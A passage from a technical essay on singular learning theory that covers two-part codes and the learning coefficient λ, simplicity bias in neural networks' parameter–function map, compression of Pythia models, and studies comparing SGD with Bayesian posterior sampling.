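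They use a two-part code. A sender wants to transmit n examples to a receiver who already knows the network's architecture. She first sends a code for one of the probability distributions the network can represent. She then sends the examples, encoded so that an example with probability p under that distribution takes about −log₂ p bits. The redundancy is the number of extra bits she needs compared with someone who encodes the examples using the true distribution.

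The sender cannot transmit weights to infinite precision, so she and the receiver agree on a finite list of distributions that includes one within some tolerance ε of every distribution the network can represent. A distribution on the list gets a short code if many settings of the weights produce a distribution within ε of it. If those settings make up a fraction V(ε) of the weight space, the code takes about −log₂ V(ε) bits.

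A smaller tolerance makes this first part longer but the encoding of the examples more efficient. The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n. If it were much larger, the mismatch would add up over the n examples, and if it were much smaller, she would be spending bits on precision that n examples can't justify. By the volume law, the redundancy is then

λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

in natural units (dividing by log 2 converts it to bits). In a regular model, the leading term is (d/2) log n. With 1,000 weights and a million examples, this is about 10,000 bits. A singular model with the same number of weights and λ = 100 needs only about 2,000.

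λ measures how fast the code describing the distribution has to grow as the data increase, and it does so better than the parameter count. But the code is short only relative to the architecture, which the receiver already has. For example, in Skalse's polynomial learner, the code for x⁴ would be about seven bits shorter than the code for the constant 1 at a million examples, because x⁴ takes up about 120 times as much volume.

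Besides Watanabe's conditions, the theorem assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly, that there are finitely many possible outcomes, and that every distribution gives each outcome at least some fixed positive probability. Urdshals and colleagues call the requirement that examples be independent a severe weakness for language. They suggest treating each chunk of training text as one example, which is reasonable for the first stage of training but doesn't cover later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

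### Why this isn't the shortest program

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the two-part code to program length. They study the Solomonoff distribution M, which gives a string the probability that a universal machine prints it when fed random bits. A program of length ℓ contributes 2^(−ℓ), so strings with short programs have high probability. For data that satisfy Watanabe's conditions and a model whose probabilities a computer can calculate, they prove that

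−log M(data) ≤ nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

where w₀ is a best-fitting setting of the weights.

The proof constructs a single program that generates data in the same way as the Bayesian model. The program starts with the whole weight space and repeatedly picks a smaller box inside the current one, with probabilities given by the prior. It draws each example using the weights at the centre of the current box. The boxes shrink fast enough that using the centre changes the probability of the t-th example by at most a factor of e^(1/t²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the total error is at most a factor of about 5.2, however many examples there are.

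Both kinds of simplicity appear in this bound. The length of the program that describes the architecture and the prior is part of the constant, and λ controls how the bound grows with n. But the inequality holds in only one direction, because M also includes every other program that could produce the data, and some of them may be much shorter.

If a coin lands heads with probability exactly 1/3, a model with one weight for this probability has λ = 1/2. After a million tosses, the λ term is about 10 bits, and it keeps growing with more tosses. A program can instead specify the number 1/3 once, using a fixed number of bits. With enough tosses, M therefore gives the data a higher probability than the bound requires. λ measures the information needed to learn a number from data without using the fact that it has a short description.

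### Compressing language models

Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether estimates of λ predict how far they could compress real networks. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and took checkpoints saved after 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. For each checkpoint, they estimated λ with SGLD and measured how much compression it took to raise the loss by a fixed amount, usually 0.5. An increase of 0.5 means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word) falls by a factor of about 1.65.

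Their main method was quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. They also tried several others:

| Method | Relation to estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Quantisation, with the range of values chosen to minimise loss | Higher λ required more values; linear fits with R² of at least 0.98 over selected checkpoints |
| Quantisation, with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, but worse linear fits |
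| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Higher λ mostly meant less compression, but the curve flattened late in training for the largest model |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Higher λ mostly meant less tolerance |
| Noise of equal size on every weight | No clear pattern |
| Removing attention heads (components of a transformer) and retraining | Results too irregular to compare with λ |

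For quantisation, R² = 0.98 means that a straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in the number of values needed. But the fits leave out some checkpoints, and they compare successive checkpoints of the same model. Estimated λ rose during training for most models, and the number of values needed followed a similar curve when Urdshals and colleagues plotted it against the training step. Any other quantity that rises steadily during training might therefore correlate with compressibility about as well. A better test would compare networks with the same architecture and amount of training but different values of λ.

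The failure with equal noise is a bit awkward because λ describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights without rescaling those changes by the weights' size. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that the weights' growth or shrinkage during training probably affected this result. That is plausible, but the same change in scale could also affect the other comparisons.

The theory also doesn't predict the straight line they found. Their argument gives roughly (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, where d is the number of weights, so the number of bits should be linear in λ. In the experiments, the number of rounding values was linear in λ instead, and this number grows exponentially with the number of bits. The formula also predicts far too few bits. Estimates of λ were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, so at a tolerance of 0.5 the formula gives well under a thousandth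 of a bit per weight, whereas rounding each weight separately to even two possible values takes one bit.

Part of the discrepancy comes from assuming that rounding is safe if a grid cell has no more volume than the low-loss region around the solution. If this region is a rectangle of length 1 and width 0.01, a square cell with the same area has sides of 0.1, which is ten times too wide to fit. When every weight is rounded equally finely, the narrowest directions limit how coarse the rounding can be, but the volume also depends on the wide ones. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their argument is less formal than the theorem.

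The estimates of λ may be inaccurate too. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and a spring of strength γ = 300. Under the formula given earlier for a quadratic direction, a direction with curvature 10 contributes only half of its full value at these settings, and one with curvature 0.1 contributes about 1%. This may partly explain the low estimates. Urdshals and colleagues report that changing the temperature affects the estimates, and that the theoretically justified temperature was too unstable to use. They regard the correlation with compressibility as an independent check that the estimates contain real information about complexity. That seems fair, as long as the estimates aren't treated as exact values of λ.

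These experiments compress a trained network's weights while keeping the loss on a given kind of text within a given tolerance, but they don't search for the shortest program that computes the same function. For example, when a network with one hidden layer represents the zigzag with 1,023 bends, halving the error always requires another 1,024 bits of precision in the weights, though a few lines of code could calculate all of those bits.

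A highly compressible network must be close to a function with low K. If we can compress the network's weights to B bits while keeping its outputs close to the original, then a program of about B bits, plus the code for the architecture and for decompressing the weights, computes nearly the same function. But a network that is hard to compress could still be computing a simple function, and we could not tell this from its estimated λ.

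## Does the bias already lie in the map from weights to functions?

A network may be biased towards simple functions before it sees any data. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis repeatedly gave a network random weights and found that it computed simple functions far more often than complex ones. They think this bias is the main reason neural networks generalise.

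Their account is also an argument from volume. The probability P(f) that random weights compute f is the prior volume of all the settings that the parameter–function map sends to f. This is directly relevant to the original puzzle, in which many functions fit the training data but differ elsewhere. If two functions both give the right label on every training example, the data change their probabilities by the same factor, so their odds in the posterior are the same as in the prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that these prior probabilities roughly satisfy

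P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the map but not on f. With a = 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

### Where the bound comes from

The bound is similar to, but weaker than, a theorem about the Solomonoff distribution, which is the distribution of outputs from a universal machine fed random bits. An output x has a probability of at least 2^(−K(x)), because its shortest program alone contributes that much. Levin proved in 1974 that the other programs for x raise this probability by at most a constant factor.

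A neural network isn't a universal machine, but Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived an upper bound for ordinary computable maps. A program that contains the map can run it on every possible input, count how often each output appears, and give short code words to the frequent outputs. An output with probability P(x) gets a code word of about −log₂ P(x) bits. We can therefore describe x by giving the map and then the code word, and since K(x) is the length of the shortest description,

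K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + (bits needed to describe the map) + constant

For example, an output that appears once in a thousand draws needs only about ten bits beyond the description of the map. Rearranging the inequality gives the bound on P(x).

The bound is only useful if the map is much simpler than its typical outputs. Neural networks with many inputs meet this condition, because a short program can evaluate the network given its weights, while a typical function of n yes-or-no inputs takes 2^n bits to describe. But the best-known experiments use n = 7, where a function takes at most about 128 bits, and a program that evaluates a network could easily be longer than that. The proof therefore guarantees little for these experiments. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that the bound works surprisingly well for small systems.

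The experiments usually approximate K with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from a compression method that scans a string and counts the distinct patterns needed to build it. The digits of π have high Lempel–Ziv complexity although a short program can print them, so Dingle and colleagues exclude maps that mostly produce such outputs. They also require the map to be nonlinear, to have many outputs, and to have many more inputs than outputs. The constants a and b account for the difference between K and its approximation.

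The bound implies that complex outputs are rare, but it allows simple outputs to be rare too. Dingle and colleagues expect most random draws to give outputs near the bound, even if many possible outputs lie far below it. One reason, given in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, is that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs, and few inputs are simple.

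An example from Dingle and colleagues shows why the map has to be simple. They filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of 1 and −1, multiplied it by strings of 32 bits, and replaced each number in the result with 0 if it was negative and 1 otherwise. Over half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but the frequent outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. Simplicity bias appeared only when they built the matrix by shifting a single simple row. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, researchers still don't know exactly which systems show simplicity bias, so we need to test neural networks directly.

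### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. A function from those inputs to that output is a list of 128 answers, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which the r-th most common function has a probability proportional to 1/r. Under this law, the most common function accounts for about 1% of draws. Every high-probability function had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and with two measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input. Changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference.

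Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws can cover only about the first ten of those orders.

They also tested a four-layer convolutional network, a design commonly used for images, on 1,000 pictures from CIFAR10. They approximated the probabilities with a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide random network. They measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely class boundaries run among the images. Labellings with low complexity were again much more probable.

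To connect P(f) with generalisation, they used a theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a learner's error in terms of its prior. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights label all m training examples correctly. If the learner picks functions that fit the data in proportion to P(f), its expected error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. They trained on 10,000 images and merged the ten classes into two, so guessing would give an error of 50%.

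| Network and data | Actual error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR10 | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR10 | 34.1% | 51.8% |

Inverting the 13.4% bound for MNIST gives a P(S) of roughly 2^(−2,000), whereas coin flips would get all 10,000 labels right with probability 2^(−10,000). For CIFAR10, the bounds are about as high as the error rate from guessing. The bounds rank the datasets in the right order of difficulty, but they don't explain why the networks did better than chance on CIFAR10.

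### Short formulas or short programs?

Mingard's Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), identifies the kind of simplicity the map favours for a small network whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks a clause such as "x₁ and not x₃". A weight of 1 requires the input to be yes, −1 requires it to be no, and 0 leaves the input out of the clause. The network outputs yes if at least one clause holds, and a final switch can reverse all its outputs.

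Logicians call such an "or" of "ands" a disjunctive normal form. Mingard measures a function's complexity by the length of its shortest formula of this form, where length counts every mention of an input. This length equals the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights with which the network can compute the function.

When we draw the weights at random, functions with short formulas are common because a short clause makes longer clauses that contain it redundant. If one unit checks "x₁", another unit can check "x₁ and x₂" without changing the output. The short clauses themselves are no more likely than long ones. With four inputs and eight hidden units, the function "x₁" has a probability of roughly one in ten thousand.

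Parity, by contrast, is yes when an odd number of inputs are yes. Flipping any single input changes the answer, so every clause must include all four inputs, and the eight units must contain exactly the eight right clauses. The probability of this is 8!/3^32, or about 2 × 10^(−11). Yet a very short program can compute parity by going through the inputs and switching its answer at each yes.

Mingard drew 100 million random settings for networks with four inputs and found all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Constant functions were the most common, and parity functions were rarer than their formula length would suggest. He then sampled networks with seven inputs that fitted part of the truth table. The networks eventually learned parities of up to four inputs, but never did better than chance on parities of six or seven. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, improved the results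 for the easier parities because it further penalises formula length.

The prior in this network therefore favours functions with short formulas of a particular form, which only partly overlap with functions that have short programs. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse guessed that fully connected networks favour functions with small Boolean circuits. This two-layer network is a counterexample, because parity has a small circuit but the network does not favour it. A deeper network might give parity a higher prior probability, much as it can represent the zigzag with fewer weights. P(f), like λ, measures simplicity relative to an architecture.

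### Weakening the bias

Networks are biased towards simple functions and also generalise, but this doesn't show that the bias causes the generalisation. To test whether it does, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, changed the strength of the bias. They used tanh units instead of ReLU and increased σ_w, which sets the spread of the initial weights. With a large σ_w, deep tanh networks become chaotic and their simplicity bias weakens. In ReLU networks, σ_w has almost no effect on the bias.

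Their networks had seven yes-or-no inputs and ten layers of 40 units. They trained each network until it fitted 64 of the 128 possible inputs perfectly, then tested it on the other 64. Networks with σ_w = 1 generalised much better than networks with σ_w = 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The σ_w = 1 networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks learned more complex ones. A learner that picked at random from all 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

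The networks with σ_w = 8 were still strongly biased in absolute terms. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), their combined probability is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

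When a = 1, every level of complexity gets about the same share of the prior. When a = 0.8, the functions with K = 120 together get about a million (2^20) times as much probability as those with K = 20. A slightly weaker bias can therefore leave nearly all the probability on complex functions.

Changing σ_w also changes where training starts, so the training process, rather than the prior, might cause the poor generalisation. To check this, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior at each level of complexity by (1 − ε)^m, the probability that a function with error ε fits all m random examples, using the error of the most accurate functions at that level. This product closely predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions for both values of σ_w. The match is good evidence that the prior explains most of the effect in these small networks, though it doesn't show whether larger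 networks train in the same way.

They found a similar pattern in networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR10 images. Test error increased with σ_w and with the number of layers, both of which make tanh networks more chaotic. They couldn't calculate the likelihoods for networks of this size, so the image results are consistent with the explanation but test it less directly.

### Prior volume and λ

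The two accounts describe the same volume in different ways. In logarithms, the volume law for a multiplicity of 1 is

log V(ε) ≈ log c + λ log ε

P(f) measures how much of the weight space gives the same outputs as the function f, whatever the loss. Differences in this volume enter the free energy through log c. The short formula keeps λ log n but drops this constant, so it leaves out the map's bias.

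The constant can even be the only term that matters. Suppose we score a network only on whether its yes-or-no answers are right. Every setting of the weights that computes the correct function then has zero loss, so V(ε) equals P(f) for any small ε, and λ = 0 whatever the correct function is. When several functions fit the training data perfectly, their prior volumes alone determine which one the posterior favours.

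With an ordinary loss, both terms contribute. Suppose two solutions fit equally well, but one has B more bits of prior volume (measured by c) and the other has a learning coefficient lower by Δλ. Ignoring any difference in multiplicity, they have equal posterior probability when n^Δλ = 2^B, or n = 2^(B/Δλ):

| Difference in prior volume | Δλ = 1.5 | Δλ = 10 | Δλ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 100 | 2 | 1.1 |
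| 40 bits | 10^8 | 16 | 1.3 |
| 128 bits | 5 × 10^25 | 7,100 | 2.4 |

In the toy model, Δλ between the 5-gon and the 6-gon is 1.5. With that Δλ, it takes about a hundred million examples to overcome a 40-bit difference in prior volume. A difference of 40 bits is not extreme, since the estimated range of P(f) for the Boolean network is about 128 bits.

To tell whether λ or prior volume matters more in a large network, we need to know how much each differs between the same two solutions. The right-hand column isn't enough to show that λ always matters more, even though Δλ could be 100 or more in such networks. The volume law holds only at small tolerances, so we can't trust it at n = 2, and differences in prior volume can also be much larger in bigger networks.

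### Does this make λ unnecessary?

Skalse thinks the bias already lies in the map from weights to functions, at least for explaining generalisation. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he argues that singular learning theory needs two extra assumptions: that the map favours simple functions and that regions with low λ usually compute simple functions. He thinks both are probably true. But if the map already favours simple functions and training picks functions roughly in proportion to their volume, we can explain generalisation without λ.

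One commenter objected that Skalse's account is also incomplete, because the upper bound on P(f) applies to every simple map, including polynomial fitting, which can generalise badly. Skalse's quartic learner satisfies the bound too, since 1 and x⁴ both have short programs. The commenter argued that a full account must explain why fewer useful simple functions have very low probability in neural networks than in other models. The bound doesn't explain this, because any simple function can have low probability without violating it. The evidence that the bias lies in the map therefore comes mainly from experiments, and the most detailed of these use very small networks.

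Murfet defended λ on different grounds, saying he values singular learning theory less for explaining generalisation than for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, which he sees as its main use. Skalse agreed that the theory could help there, and that phase transitions would be hard to study through the parameter–function map.

However, a fixed prior over functions can produce transitions. If a simple function has 40 more bits of prior probability but fits worse by 0.01 nats per example, it loses its lead after about 2,800 examples. The toy model's switch near n = 650 doesn't rule out this explanation, because the switch would happen in the same place if the 5-gon had a fixed lead of about 19 bits (using the full gap in L). But Chen and colleagues calculated the λ values from the geometry of the solutions, whereas we would have to choose the 19 bits to match the result.

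A fixed prior volume also makes less sense for the toy model because its outputs are continuous. The chance that random weights compute exactly the same function as a given 5-gon is zero, so we have to count weights that match it to within about 1/n. The prior volumes for the two polygons therefore change as the data grow. Between n = 100 and n = 10,000, a difference of 1.5 in λ shifts the ratio of these volumes by about ten bits.

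Skalse's claim therefore works best for classifiers scored only on whether their answers are right. For continuous outputs, we need to know how the volume changes with the tolerance, and λ gives that rate when the volume law holds.

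## Do trained networks resemble samples from a posterior?

Training takes a finite number of steps from one random starting point, so a solution could hold nearly all the posterior probability and still be hard to reach. In that case, we could not use λ or prior volume to predict which function training finds.

Skalse doesn't find this objection serious. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he says that gradient descent is empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling. Murfet replied that he probably sees a bigger gap between the two than Skalse does.

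### Comparing function probabilities

Skalse's view rests on a study he took part in, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). The study measured how often training ends at each function and compared this with the function's posterior probability. Its main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits in MNIST. The researchers trained it on 10,000 images from up to a million random starts, and stopped each run once the network labelled every training image correctly. They identified the network's function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, which can be labelled in 2^100, or about 10^30, ways.

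The posterior in this experiment is the distribution we would get by drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit all 10,000 images. Such networks are too rare to find this way, so Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior with an infinite-width Gaussian process, as Valle Pérez and colleagues had done for the prior.

The two distributions matched closely. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the approximate posterior. Both distributions put about 90% of their probability on the same few tens of functions, and their probabilities for each of these functions were usually within a factor of ten of each other. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD.

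The agreement across hundreds of functions is a little less impressive than it seems. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so we can estimate a function's probability by multiplying the error probabilities of single images. The match therefore mostly reflects agreement about which of the 100 images are hard.

A small test set also makes small differences hard to detect. If the same error rates held on 10,000 test images and errors were independent, a posterior sample would make about 161 errors and an SGD network about 188, each with a standard deviation of about 13. We could then often tell from a single network's score which method had produced it.

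The match also depends on the data. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the approximate posterior. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability, but only 24.3% of training runs ended at one of them.

Training settings also affect the trained network, although the posterior doesn't depend on them. With Adam, a common variant of SGD, and cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Making the steps four times larger then lowered it to 2.14%. With squared loss, larger batches improved generalisation.

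Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order. They separate the question of why networks generalise at all from the question of how tuning improves them further. Guessing gives an error of 50% on this task, so whether the final error is 1% or 3%, the posterior accounts for most of the improvement over guessing. That is a fair defence if the aim is to explain why networks avoid the many bad solutions. But the energy–entropy tradeoff describes which of two good solutions with slightly different losses the posterior favours, and the defence doesn't cover that case.

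### Why might they match?

Gradient descent produces an exact sample from the posterior in the earlier linear regression with 1,000 weights and 100 examples, provided that the examples contain no noise and the starting weights are drawn from the prior, a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. Each gradient step changes the weights by a combination of the 100 training inputs, so it moves them in at most 100 directions. The data determine the final position in those directions, and the weights keep their random starting values in the other 900.

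The posterior also leaves the prior unchanged in those 900 directions, so the endpoint of gradient descent is an exact posterior sample. Mingard and colleagues credit this result to Matthews and colleagues (2017). The result is relevant to neural networks because very wide ones behave almost linearly when trained with small steps.

The match depends on where training starts. If all the weights start at zero, gradient descent always ends at the posterior mean. Suppose the true weights also come from the prior. Given the data, the true weights and a posterior sample are then independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected squared difference between their predictions is twice the posterior variance. The expected squared error of the posterior mean is equal to that variance. Starting at zero therefore halves the error compared with a posterior sample, even though the model, the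 data and the training method are the same.

There is no such theorem for finite nonlinear networks. Mingard and colleagues argue heuristically from basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which training reaches each function. If one function has many orders of magnitude more volume than another, it probably also has the larger basin. They compare this to evolution, where random mutation tends to find common molecular structures first because there are more ways to produce them.

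This argument works best when one function has far more volume than the others. It would explain why the correlation weakened with random labels, since the posterior was less strongly biased in that case. It gives no reason to expect a match among functions with similar volumes.

### Drawing networks until one fits

With very little data, we can avoid the infinite-width approximation and sample the posterior directly. We draw all the weights at random, check whether the network fits the training set, and repeat until one does. Researchers call this guess and check. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) points out that this is the same as posterior sampling if we score networks only on whether their answers are right. The number of tries needed limits the method to small problems, because a random labelling fits 16 yes-or-no examples on average once in 65,536 tries.

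Chiang and colleagues had used this method to argue that random networks generalise about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of that result to the starting weights. They took LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and produced 2,000 fitting networks with each method:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
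|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had drawn their starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large make the network's outputs large, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is tiny and the gradients nearly vanish. SGD then stops improving the network while some training images are still close to the boundary between the classes. With standard starting weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from those images.

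The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in one of this network's layers by a positive number doesn't change its predictions. Standard initialisation therefore improves only SGD. The random networks found by guess and check have an error rate of 17.2%, more than four times that of SGD with standard initialisation.

Training for longer after the network already fits does not seem to fully explain the difference. Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data, whereas Mingard and colleagues usually stopped at the first perfect fit. But Peleg and Hein also tested networks after a single pass. After correcting for the scale of the weights, these networks had about the same losses as the random ones, and they still did better on test images than random networks with the same corrected loss.

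Making the network wider improved SGD's test accuracy but had little effect on the random networks, so volume doesn't explain the benefit of width here. Making it deeper hurt both methods by similar amounts, which suggests that this effect comes from the architecture.

These results are strong evidence that, when training data are very scarce, SGD doesn't simply sample from the networks that fit them. But 16 images of two digits is an extreme case, and Mingard and colleagues observed the match with 10,000 images.

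### Does the gap close with more data?

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested the range in between. They trained networks on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes, with each weight restricted to −1 or 1. Guess and check would take far too long here, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy.

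The algorithm walks through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and it favours moves towards combinations that seem rare. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates give the relative number of networks with each one. The largest runs took almost four weeks.

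Among networks that fit every training image, the counts had a sharp peak at one test accuracy, so a random draw would almost certainly land near it. For the smallest of their three networks, the results were:

| Dataset | Training images | Random draw | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
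| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training over random draws generally shrinks as the data grow. In percentage points, the gap is smaller at 600 images than at 30 for all three networks on both datasets. But random draws did worse in every comparison, and on MNIST the ratio of their error rate to that of gradient descent was higher at 600 images than at 30 for all three networks. With SGD instead of full gradient descent, the ratio fell for the smallest network, so the trend depends on the optimiser as well as the measure.

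With enough data, any method that learns the true function should agree with guess and check, whatever its inductive bias. Suppose a random network computes the true function with probability p. Guess and check, which draws random networks until one fits the training data, then needs about 1/p tries at most, so it effectively chooses from about 1/p functions. By standard learning theory, its error is at most roughly ln(1/p) divided by the number of examples. If p = 2^(−100), this bound is 0.7% with 10,000 examples, but it exceeds 100% with 16. Agreement between SGD and guess and check at low error is therefore weak evidence that they have the same inductive bias, and comparisons with less data are more informative.

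### Measuring the entropy of good and bad solutions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite gap in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They treated a network's weights like the positions of particles in a molecular simulation, let them move, and estimated the entropy at each combination of training loss and test performance. This let them compare, at each training loss, the test performance that occupied the most volume in weight space with the performance SGD reached.

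The highest-entropy networks usually did as well as networks trained with SGD, or better. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that the advantage is larger in narrower networks. Pakman and colleagues report that it disappeared in one of the examples once the network was wide enough. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) also found that networks trained with Adam had much worse test accuracy than a typical network at the same training loss.

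These results support the idea that good solutions occupy most of the low-loss volume, which Chiang and colleagues named the volume hypothesis. But they don't show that SGD samples from that volume. If the networks SGD finds generalise better or worse than typical networks that fit the training data, SGD is finding atypical networks.

Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the amount of data, with Peleg and Hein at the low end and Yang and colleagues at the high end. The networks in these studies also differ in size, so the number of images per weight might matter instead:

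| Experiment on MNIST | Training images | Weights | Images per weight | Posterior or typical network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakman and colleagues, smallest network | 300 | 75,958 | 0.004 | 66.6% | 78.3% (SGD) |
| Pakman and colleagues, smallest network | 600 | 75,958 | 0.008 | 75.0% | 81.7% (SGD) |
| Mingard and colleagues | 10,000 | about 1.9 million | 0.005 | 98.4% | 98.1% |

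The number of images per weight doesn't explain the pattern by itself, since Mingard and colleagues had about as few images per weight as Pakman and colleagues but found almost no gap. The studies also differ in their tasks, kinds of weights and ways of estimating the posterior, so we can't yet say which of these factors determines whether SGD does better or worse than a typical fitting network. A single experiment that varied the numbers of both images and weights in the same architecture would help a lot.

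### When training memorises

In the comments on Skalse's post, Vaintrob pointed out that small networks can learn a general method for adding numbers modulo a prime, but training sometimes produces a network that has only memorised the examples. He thinks we can't explain this without recognising that SGD and Bayesian sampling are very different.

Skalse replied that the memorising solution also has some posterior probability, so we should expect to see it occasionally. He asked whether it turns up much more often than the posterior predicts. That is the right question, and it is a demanding test. If one run in 20 memorises, the free energies of the two solutions would have to differ by only log 19, or about 3, for the posterior to match that frequency.

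Such a close match is possible, but it shouldn't last as the dataset grows. Suppose both solutions fit the training data perfectly, and the training loss has a learning coefficient 50 higher around the memorising one. Going from 1,000 to 1,100 examples then lowers the log odds of memorising by about 50 × log 1.1 ≈ 4.8. A memorisation rate of one run in 20 would fall to about one in 2,000. If training occasionally memorised over a wide range of dataset sizes, this would be strong evidence against the posterior as a description of where training ends.

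*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* offers a physical explanation for memorisation. When a liquid cools too quickly, its molecules can get stuck in a disordered arrangement and form a glass. According to the abstract, gradient-based optimisers can similarly "cool" the weights too fast and trap the network in a solution that doesn't generalise. On this account, the solution that generalises has higher entropy, but training hasn't had time to find it.

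### Sampling and sharpening the posterior

*Entropy-SGD* (2016) ran a sampler on a full-sized network, using SGLD, the noisy version of SGD. On CIFAR10, SGLD had a test error of 9.89%, against 7.81% for the paper's own method, which adapts gradient descent to seek wide valleys. The paper reports that it is difficult to get errors similar to SGD's with SGLD or more sophisticated samplers. However, a sampler may do badly because it hasn't run long enough to reach the posterior, so we can't infer from these results how good the posterior itself is.

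Mingard and colleagues mention that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences from SGD when they sampled finite-width networks instead of using a Gaussian process. Wenzel and colleagues also found that predictions improved when they sharpened the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power β above 1, as if each example had appeared β times. This is now called the cold posterior effect.

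If trained networks resemble a sharpened posterior, the tradeoff still exists but favours degenerate solutions only up to a smaller sample size. The leading terms of the free energy become βnL + λ log(βn), so the critical sample size is divided by β. In the toy model of superposition, β = 10 would move the switch between the 5-gon and the 6-gon from about 650 examples to about 65.

Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used a sampler that needed much more compute and got a more favourable result. Their posterior averages predicted better than ordinary training on standard test sets, and most of the benefit of sharpening disappeared without data augmentation. But the same averages did worse than ordinary training when the test inputs were corrupted or came from a different distribution. Two methods can therefore have similar accuracy on familiar data while relying on solutions that behave differently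 on other data. These results are also for averages over many networks, which usually predict better than a single network drawn from the same posterior.

Guess and check has a related limitation, because it treats all fitting networks alike. Suppose one network gives each of 16 correct labels a probability of 0.6, and another gives each a probability of 0.99. The posterior with cross-entropy loss multiplies the odds of the second network relative to the first by (0.99/0.6)^16, or about 3,000, while guess and check leaves those odds unchanged. Some of SGD's advantage in Peleg and Hein's experiments could therefore come from its different loss rather than from a departure from the posterior for that loss.

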